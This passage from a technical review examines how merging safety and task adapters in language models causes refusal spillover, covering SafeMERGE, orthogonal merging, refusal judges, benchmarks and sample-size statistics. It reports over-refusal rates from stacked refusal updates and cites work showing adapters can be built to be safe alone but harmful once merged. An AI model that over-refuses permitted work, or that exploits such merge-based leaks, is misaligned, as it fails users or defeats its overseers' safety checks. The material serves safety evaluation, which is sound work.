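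The paper describes the loss as a collapse of the ability to recognise harm, but the models may have lost only the answer format. Guessing among four levels would score about 25%, so a score of 12.7% suggests that the merged model often gave no valid label. The original model, which was not trained in the format, scored 0.3%. Zhao and colleagues found that a model can represent a prompt as harmful independently of whether it refuses, so testing the merged model's activations could show whether it still recognises harm.

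Two updates conflict more directly when one strengthens refusal and the other reduces over-refusal. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) found that standard merging methods did not resolve this conflict.

### Merging only some layers or directions

A merge can also be selective. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, start with an adapter trained on an ordinary task, which often weakens refusal as a side effect, and bring in a safety adapter only in the layers that seem to need it. For each layer they compute

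V = (weights of the chat model) − (weights of the pretrained model)

and use V to project the task adapter's update onto the directions that safety training changed. If the cosine between the update and its projection is below a threshold, usually 0.6 to 0.8, they replace the update with a weighted average of the task and safety adapters. They leave the other layers alone.

These are the results after training on school mathematics:

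| Model | Harmful answers, original | Harmful answers, task adapter | Harmful answers, SafeMERGE | Mathematics, task adapter | Mathematics, SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.0% | 27.8% | 7.5% | 27.4% | 27.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3% | 28.3% | 8.8% | 78.2% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 18.2% | 25.3% | 8.2% | 70.1% | 72.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.2% | 22.1% | 10.1% | 77.0% | 78.4% |

SafeMERGE removed most of the harm that the task adapter had added, and in three models it reduced harm below the original rate, with almost no loss in mathematics performance. Plain averaging was the most reliable way to combine the selected layers, while TIES worked in some cases and failed in others.

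How the layers were chosen mattered. When Djuhera and colleagues selected layers by the distance between updates instead of their direction, Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers to 17.4% of prompts and its mathematics score fell to 42.1%. V may not isolate safety, since Ponkshe and colleagues found that the main directions of this same difference also matter for mathematics. The main comparison counts only harmful answers, so it can't show whether the safety adapter caused over-refusal.

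Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak to Protect*, select directions instead of layers. Their merge combines a customer's task adapter, B_U A_U, with a safety adapter whose update is W_R. A QR decomposition of B_U gives a matrix Q whose columns are orthogonal and span the task adapter's output directions. The merged update is

½ [B_U A_U + (I − αQQᵀ)W_R]

At α = 1, this removes everything the safety adapter writes into the task adapter's output directions, and at α = 0 it is a plain average. They tested it on Llama 3 8B, with customer data that was 90% mathematics and 10% harmful answers:

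| Merge | Harmful answers | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| No safety adapter | 18.0% | 75.4% |
| Plain average (α = 0) | 4.7% | 74.0% |
| α = 0.1 | 8.4% | 77.5% |
| α = 1 | 8.7% | 76.2% |

Making the adapters more orthogonal raised mathematics scores by two to four points but nearly doubled the harmful answers. The gain is not much larger than the variation between training runs, which was about one point.

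In these tests, a temporary adapter had kept the customer's adapter from learning much from the harmful examples. Without that protection, orthogonal merging did worse than plain averaging. Harmful answers rose from 9.6% to 21.8%, and the mathematics score fell from 67.3% to 56.6%. Ham and colleagues explain that the task adapter's directions now included harmful changes, which the merge preserved as if they were part of the task. A safety adapter has to act on the same directions as harmful changes to counter them, so removing the overlap can protect those changes.

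### Are tightening and relaxing symmetric?

Safety updates are separate in the weights. Song and Zheng point out that subtracting one can remove the behaviour that adding it provides. Kasliwal and colleagues say the same of their edits, so they plan to release the strengthened models openly but give the separate edits only to vetted applicants.

The effects on behaviour are mirror images, but they appear on different prompts. Suppose a harmful off-target prompt has a margin of 4 and a harmless prompt has a margin of −4, and each of two updates shifts both margins by 2. With the logistic curve, the refusal probabilities are:

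| Prompt | Original model | Two tightening updates | Two relaxing updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, off-target | 98.2% | 99.97% | 50% |
| Harmless | 1.8% | 50% | 0.03% |

Spillover from tightening refusal barely shows up on harmful prompts that the model already refuses. The same is true of spillover from relaxing refusal when the prompts are harmless. The C-Δθ edits showed clear spillover on harmful prompts only because the original models answered many of the SORRY-Bench prompts.

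Palette's merged adapters leaked more than its single ones in the Llama models, whereas merging C-Δθ edits mostly reduced over-refusal. This doesn't show that tightening is safer to merge, because Palette adds updates at full strength and C-Δθ averages them. Another experiment by Kasliwal and colleagues suggests what full-strength addition could do. For Gemma 3 4B, they trained LoRA adapters across all layers, one to refuse health prompts and one to comply, and added the difference at several strengths:

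| Strength | Health prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 13.4% | 0.6% |
| 1.0 | 47.2% | 4.2% |
| 1.5 | 89.0% | 40.2% |
| 2.0 | 99.0% | 89.2% |

Strength 1.5 gives the same weights as merging three copies of the update at strength 0.5. One copy adds 0.2 points of over-refusal, so if the effects were additive, three would bring the rate to 1.0%, but the model refused 40.2% of harmless prompts. Identical copies are an extreme case, since adapters for different domains overlap less. Still, updates that strengthen refusal and look harmless individually can combine into severe over-refusal, just as updates that relax refusal can combine into a leak.

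Training on the target domain alone can also cause too much refusal or too little. Kasliwal and colleagues trained ordinary LoRA adapters only on refusals in one category, and the models refused between 18.6% and 99.2% of harmless prompts. Mushtaq and colleagues trained a physical-safety adapter without examples from other domains, and it lowered refusal almost everywhere.

Users notice and complain within hours if a model refuses 40% of harmless prompts. But if it has begun to answer harmful requests in an off-target domain, only people who send such requests will see the change, so the provider has to look for this leak deliberately.

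## How should spillover be measured?

To find spillover, a provider has to test the merged model in domains where nobody asked for a change. The published tests of merged Palette adapters and C-Δθ edits only partly did this. A laboratory could run a fuller test with existing tools, but the result would depend on how it scores refusals and on the choice and number of prompts.

### A matrix of models and domains

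The laboratory first writes down which domains each adapter may change and how much spillover it will accept in other domains. It then collects prompts for every sensitive domain, adds harmless ones, and keeps all of them out of adapter training. At least one domain should be new to every adapter, since users will send requests that no training set covered.

The original model, each adapter alone and each merged model then answer the same prompts, with the same settings and chat formatting, since small differences in formatting affect the results. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2 and Gemma's compliance with unsafe requests rose by 7 to 30 percentage points when the formatting tokens were missing.

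The results form a matrix with a row for each model and a column for each domain. These refusal rates are invented:

| Model | Chemistry | Hate speech | Cybersecurity | Biology | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 99% | 98% | 96% | 3% |
| Chemistry adapter | 9% | 98% | 96% | 86% | 2% |
| Hate-speech adapter | 96% | 8% | 97% | 96% | 2% |
| Additive prediction | 8% | 7% | 95% | 86% | 1% |
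| Merged | 10% | 9% | 83% | 84% | 2% |

The merged model leaks by 12 points in biology and 15 in cybersecurity, but the two leaks need different remedies. The chemistry adapter causes most of the biology leak by itself, so the laboratory should retrain that adapter. In cybersecurity, the two adapters, each tested alone, account for only 3 of the 15 points in total, and the other 12 appear only after the merge.

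Tests of single adapters can't rule out a leak like the one in cybersecurity, because they don't measure how close a prompt is to the threshold or how the adapters interact. Palette's disinformation and sexual-content adapters caused such a leak in Llama 2. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone can deliberately build models that are safe alone but unsafe once merged. This gives providers that accept outside adapters another reason to test the merged model itself.

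### Refusal rate or margin?

The refusal rate is the right measure for release decisions, because it describes the behavior users will see. The margin is better for diagnosing why a merge causes spillover, and it shows refusals weakening before any prompt crosses the threshold.

A margin based on the first token, like the score Tan and colleagues use to choose refusal directions, can mislead because some answers open with an apology and then help, while others open with "Sure" and give nothing useful. If a model reasons before it answers, its first token may also be a poor predictor of the outcome. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends token probabilities only for tests without such reasoning. For tests with it, the laboratory can sample several answers to each prompt and average their scores.

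Miller also advises against lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls randomness, just to get steadier scores. In refusal tests, a lower temperature could hide a leak. Suppose a merge cuts the probability of refusing a prompt from 90% to 60%. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely option, so it may refuse both before and after the merge. But if a user of the deployed model makes five independent attempts, the chance of getting at least one answer rises from 41% to 92%.

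### What counts as a refusal?

The scoring method that takes the least compute is to search the answer for phrases such as "I cannot help". Tan and colleagues used this kind of keyword matching for Palette. The alternative is a judge, a language model that reads and labels the answer.

Published error rates for methods of detecting refusals vary widely. Joad and colleagues checked two of these methods against human labels, using responses to the 450 prompts of XSTest, a benchmark of unsafe requests and harmless ones that resemble them. WildGuard, a judge model, matched the human consensus on 96.3% of responses, and phrase matching did so on 90.0%. The corresponding values of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, were 0.93 and 0.80.

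Xie and colleagues found much lower agreement on SORRY-Bench:

| Scoring method | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0.37 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.39 |
| WildGuard | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on human labels | 0.81 |

Part of the difference comes from what Xie and colleagues asked, which was whether an answer gives substantial help with the unsafe request. They counted an answer that warns the user and then helps as compliance, and nonsense as refusal. Half of the answers they labelled were also responses to reworded, translated or encoded prompts, which produce many odd replies. The fine-tuned Mistral judge had an advantage because it was trained on labels from the same annotators.

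Keyword matching can exaggerate a leak in a merged model by counting nonsense as compliance, or hide one by counting an apology followed by instructions as refusal. Written rules for borderline answers make either method more consistent. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a vague deflection and a reply without the actionable details both count as refusals, while a request for missing information counts as ambiguous. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) adds a category for partial refusals and counts each as half a refusal. Its judge, GPT-4o, disagreed with human labels on two of 250 answers, both times over whether a refusal was partial or full.

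Studies that use several classifiers must also decide how to combine their results. Kasliwal and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if either of their two classifiers flags it. This catches refusals that one classifier misses, but in a test for leaks it could count real compliance as refusal. For malicious code, *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) describes a growing practice of using judges from several vendors, taking a majority vote (such as three of five), and reporting how well the judges agree.

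A judge that detects harm can't replace one that detects refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) tried the harm classifier Llama Guard 3 on answers to harmless prompts, and it usually found less over-refusal in fine-tuned models than phrase matching did. Harm judges can also miss harm. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language safety benchmark, one judge labelled an answer safe even though it faithfully translated harmful content.

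### Correcting for the judge

If the laboratory knows a judge's error rates, it can correct the measured refusal rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that, for refusals, becomes

true refusal rate = (measured rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where q₁ is the share of real refusals that the judge recognises and q₀ is the share of compliant answers that it recognises. Take a judge with q₁ = 98% and q₀ = 70%. If a merge lowers the true refusal rate from 95% to 85%, the judge reports a fall from 94.6% to 87.8%. A leak of 10 points looks like one of 6.8, because the judge mistakes some of the new compliance for refusal. The formula recovers the true rates.

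The laboratory has to estimate q₀ and q₁ from answers that people have also labelled, which adds uncertainty. In one example by Lee and colleagues, with a weaker judge and unlimited test prompts, a confidence interval narrower than ten points required about 200 human labels.

A judge's error rates may also differ between the models it marks. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied judges that marked two models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's value of q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Using the same error rates to correct both models' results could reverse the sign of the estimated difference between them, with apparent confidence.

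Merging could cause the same problem if it changes how a model words its refusals. Suppose the original and merged models both truly refuse 95% of prompts, but the merged model uses unfamiliar wording, so the judge recognises only 88% of its refusals. With q₀ still at 70%, the measured rate falls from 94.6% to 85.1%, and the laboratory would wrongly conclude that there was a leak of nearly ten points. People should therefore label answers from the merged models too, without knowing which model wrote them. They can also read every answer that the judge marks as compliant, since at a refusal rate of 95% there are only about 22 in 430. Checking a random sample of the answers marked as refusals would let them estimate how much compliance the judge has missed.

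### What the leaked answers contain

Two merges with the same refusal rate may differ greatly in the harm they allow. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 631 requests to design toxin-like proteins. Software then checked whether each output was a biologically plausible protein and probably toxic. GPT-5.2 refused 42.3% of the requests and DeepSeek-V3 refused none, yet similar shares of their responses passed every check (24.1% and 24.4%). Across all the models, the refusal rate was almost uncorrelated with the share that passed (−0.05). Passing these checks doesn't mean a protein would work in a laboratory.

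The main reason is that many of the models that complied freely lacked the ability to produce a plausible protein. An original model and its merged version should have similar abilities, so a fall in refusal between them is better evidence of added risk than a difference in refusal between two unrelated models. Very high refusal rates were still informative in this study, since all five models that refused more than 90% of requests had pass rates of 1.1% or less.

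General-purpose judges can't reliably supply the missing information about harm. The best judge Quan and colleagues tried detected only 17.5% of the sequences that passed the checks. For expert domains, a laboratory needs either questions with known answers, like those Tan and colleagues used for chemistry, biology and cybersecurity, or specialists to grade the leaked answers.

### Prompts that belong to two domains

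A request for a false news story that incites hatred of a minority is both hate speech and disinformation. If the test set labels it only as disinformation, an adapter trained to relax refusals of hate speech will seem to spill over into disinformation when the model answers it. For example, if 15 of 100 disinformation prompts are also hateful and the adapter makes the model answer all 15 instead of refusing them, measured refusal of disinformation falls by 15 points, even though the model still refuses every prompt that is only disinformation.

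When a prompt belongs to several domains, whether answering it counts as a leak depends on the policy. Under a strict rule, the user needs clearance for every one of those domains. Under a lenient rule, one clearance is enough. The choice of rule still matters after a merge, because a prompt can combine permitted domains with a forbidden one. For example, under the strict rule, a user with clearance for hate speech and disinformation would still be refused a story that also called for violence.

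Under the strict rule, the model should refuse hateful disinformation with either adapter alone and answer with both. Additive effects on refusal rates can't produce this pattern. If the model refuses 100% of these prompts in the first three rows of the matrix and 0% in the merged row, the interaction is −100 points and the model has followed the policy exactly. The same pattern on cybersecurity prompts would be a serious safety failure. Mixed prompts therefore need their own columns, labelled with every domain they belong to, and the laboratory should decide the correct response before it sees any results.

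### Controls

A merged model that refuses nothing, or produces only nonsense, can score well on a badly chosen measure. The matrix therefore needs harmless prompts that sound dangerous, as in XSTest, and ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. The ability tests matter because nonsense counts as refusal under the SORRY-Bench rules, so a damaged model can appear safe.

Over-refusal and harmful compliance should be reported separately. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) combines them into one XSTest error rate, weighting over-refusal by 250/450 and harmful compliance by 200/450. If a merge cuts over-refusal from 20% to 10% but raises harmful compliance from 5% to 17.5%, the combined rate stays at 13.3%.

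Merged models should also relax refusals in their target domains by the same amount as the models they are compared with. Kasliwal and colleagues do similar matching for methods that strengthen refusals. They tune each method to a similar refusal rate on harmful prompts before comparing over-refusal, so that no method looks better just because it refuses more of everything. For adapters that relax refusals, the laboratory could scale each model until it refuses, say, 10% of target prompts, and then compare refusal elsewhere. Without this step, a merge could seem safer only because it relaxed refusals less in the target domains, as may have happened with Palette in Qwen.

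Another control replaces one adapter with a random update of the same size in each matrix. If merging the chemistry and hate-speech adapters lowers cybersecurity refusal by 15 points, and merging the chemistry adapter with a random update lowers it by 14, the drop has little to do with the hate-speech training. This control takes several random updates, since any one may be unusual. It is still a weak control, because most of a random update's effect may fall in directions the model hardly uses. An adapter of the same size trained on something harmless, such as cooking, would be a stricter one.

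Varying the merge weights shows how close a merge is to failure. The laboratory can apply both adapters at 50%, 75%, 100% and 125% of their normal strength. If cybersecurity refusal is 97% at full strength and 70% at 125%, the merge passes at full strength, but many prompts are near the threshold, and adding a third adapter could make the model stop refusing them. These tests need no further training. For a few important pairs, the laboratory can also vary each adapter's strength separately to see which one causes the spillover.

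### Which benchmarks have enough detail?

SORRY-Bench divides requests most finely, into 44 categories ranging from fraud to advice on adult content. It has only ten basic prompts per category, so one answer changes a category's refusal rate by ten percentage points. If a model refuses all ten, its true compliance rate in that category could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The benchmark is useful for spotting which domains deserve a larger test.

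Some of the benchmark's categories can reveal little spillover in many models. Most of the 56 models that Xie and colleagues tested already answered the requests for legal advice, so an adapter would have few refusals to remove. Harassment and child-related crimes are better categories to use, since the average model complied with only about one in ten of those prompts.

GenHarm, by contrast, has more than 200 prompts in each domain, but its five domains are broad. One of them, "illegal activity", is too broad for a provider that wants to separate drugs from fraud. WMDP has 3,668 questions, but they cover only three expert domains, and models answer many of them instead of refusing. Tan and colleagues sensibly selected questions that one model refused and tested the adapters on another. If they had selected prompts that a model refused in a single sampled attempt and then retested the same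 model, its refusal rate would have fallen even without an adapter.

Newer benchmarks go deeper into single subjects. The requests from Quan and colleagues cover seven types of toxin. SecureBio's BioTIER, which has a separate tier for verified researchers, comes closest to a clearance policy. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* reviews thirteen collections of malicious-code prompts, but no single panel of judges has scored them all yet. *Who Judges the Judges?* reports refusal by category, but only as a share of the answers already labelled safe. That figure excludes harmful answers, so it can't measure leaks.

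None of these covers ten neighbouring domains with hundreds of prompts each, so a provider would have to write many of the prompts itself. Their wording should resemble what cleared professionals send. When Xie and colleagues rephrased unsafe requests in technical terms, compliance rose by 8 to 19 points in all eight models they tested.

### How many prompts?

Suppose a merge lowers refusal from 95% to 90%, and the laboratory wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. If the two models answer different prompts, the number of prompts for each is

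n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.05² ≈ 430

The first factor reflects the significance level and the power, the second is the variance of the difference, and the last is the square of the fall. Halving the fall roughly quadruples the number.

Miller recommends giving both models the same prompts and analysing the difference on each one. Some prompts are easy to refuse and others are borderline, and in a comparison on the same prompts this variation largely cancels out. What remains depends on how many prompts change in each direction:

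| Test | Newly answered | Newly refused | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts for each model | – | – | 432 |
| Same prompts | 7% | 2% | 275 |
| Same prompts | 5% | 0% | 149 |

These numbers are approximate, and an exact test would need slightly more prompts when so few responses change. An interaction is harder to detect because it combines four measured rates. Suppose the original model refuses 98% of prompts, the model with either adapter alone refuses 95%, and the merged model refuses 87%, five points below the additive prediction. The laboratory would need about 715 prompts per model if each model received different prompts. If all the models received the same prompts, it could need as few as 149 in total, provided that no prompt changed back to refusal and the two adapters alone made the model stop refusing different prompts.

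Rewording old prompts adds less information than writing new ones. Xie and colleagues produced 20 variants of every SORRY-Bench prompt, so a category has 210 prompts but only ten underlying requests. If results for two versions of the same request correlate at 0.5, the 210 prompts give about as much information as 19 independent ones. Miller gives a formula for standard errors that accounts for such groups. On a reading test where many questions share a passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

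Sampling more answers per prompt helps up to a point. In Miller's example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 points to 7.5. But more answers can't make up for a narrow choice of prompts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes performance on a fixed benchmark from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Leaks matter in the wider population, so the error bars have to include the uncertainty from choosing the prompts. NIST also demonstrates statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty separately. A version for refusals could help distinguish an interaction between adapters from prompts that were already close to the refusal threshold before the merge.

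Official guidance now recommends error bars but gives little advice on refusal. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, open for comment until March 2026, recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, according to Executive Gov. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, but explicitly excludes refusal testing from its scope.

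### How many combinations?

Ten adapters give 45 pairs and 120 triples. A pair leaves eight domains off-target and a triple leaves seven, so testing them all gives 45 × 8 + 120 × 7 = 1,200 off-target results. Even if no merge caused spillover, about 60 of these would look significant at the 5% level. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by 1,200, but this raises the number of prompts in the first calculation from about 430 to 1,340. Screening everything at the 5% level and retesting the significant results with a larger set of new prompts takes fewer prompts overall.

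Statistical significance is the wrong standard for approving a merge, because a small test will rarely find a significant leak. Suppose a merged model newly answers four of 100 prompts and newly refuses none. The result isn't significant, but the true share of newly answered prompts could be as high as 9.9%. The laboratory should instead require the whole confidence interval for that share to lie below the largest leak it will accept. A merge then fails by default if the test is small. This rule needs no correction for multiple comparisons across the domains of one combination, since the merge has to pass in all of them. If many combinations are tested, some merges that exceed the limit will still be approved, because a merge just over it can pass about one time in twenty.

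Human labelling may be much harder to scale than computing, at least for small models. The original model, ten single adapters and all merged pairs and triples make 176 models, which would produce about 757,000 answers to 430 prompts in each of ten domains. Xie and colleagues' fine-tuned judge scores 440 answers in about 11 seconds on one A100 processor, so it could score them all in just over five hours, though generating them would take longer. Collecting 200 human labels for each of the 1,013 possible merges of the ten adapters would require more than 200,000 labels.

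It makes sense to test every pair and then choose among the larger sets, starting with those that customers request, followed by those that contain a leaky pair. A random sample is also necessary, because a triple can leak even if its three pairs don't. If 30 randomly chosen triples are all clean, as many as nine of the 120 could still leak at 95% confidence. The random triples can also show how well the results for single adapters and pairs predict larger merges.

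A provider that merges on demand doesn't need to test all 1,013 combinations in advance. It can test each one when the first customer qualifies for it, and withhold the merged model until it passes.
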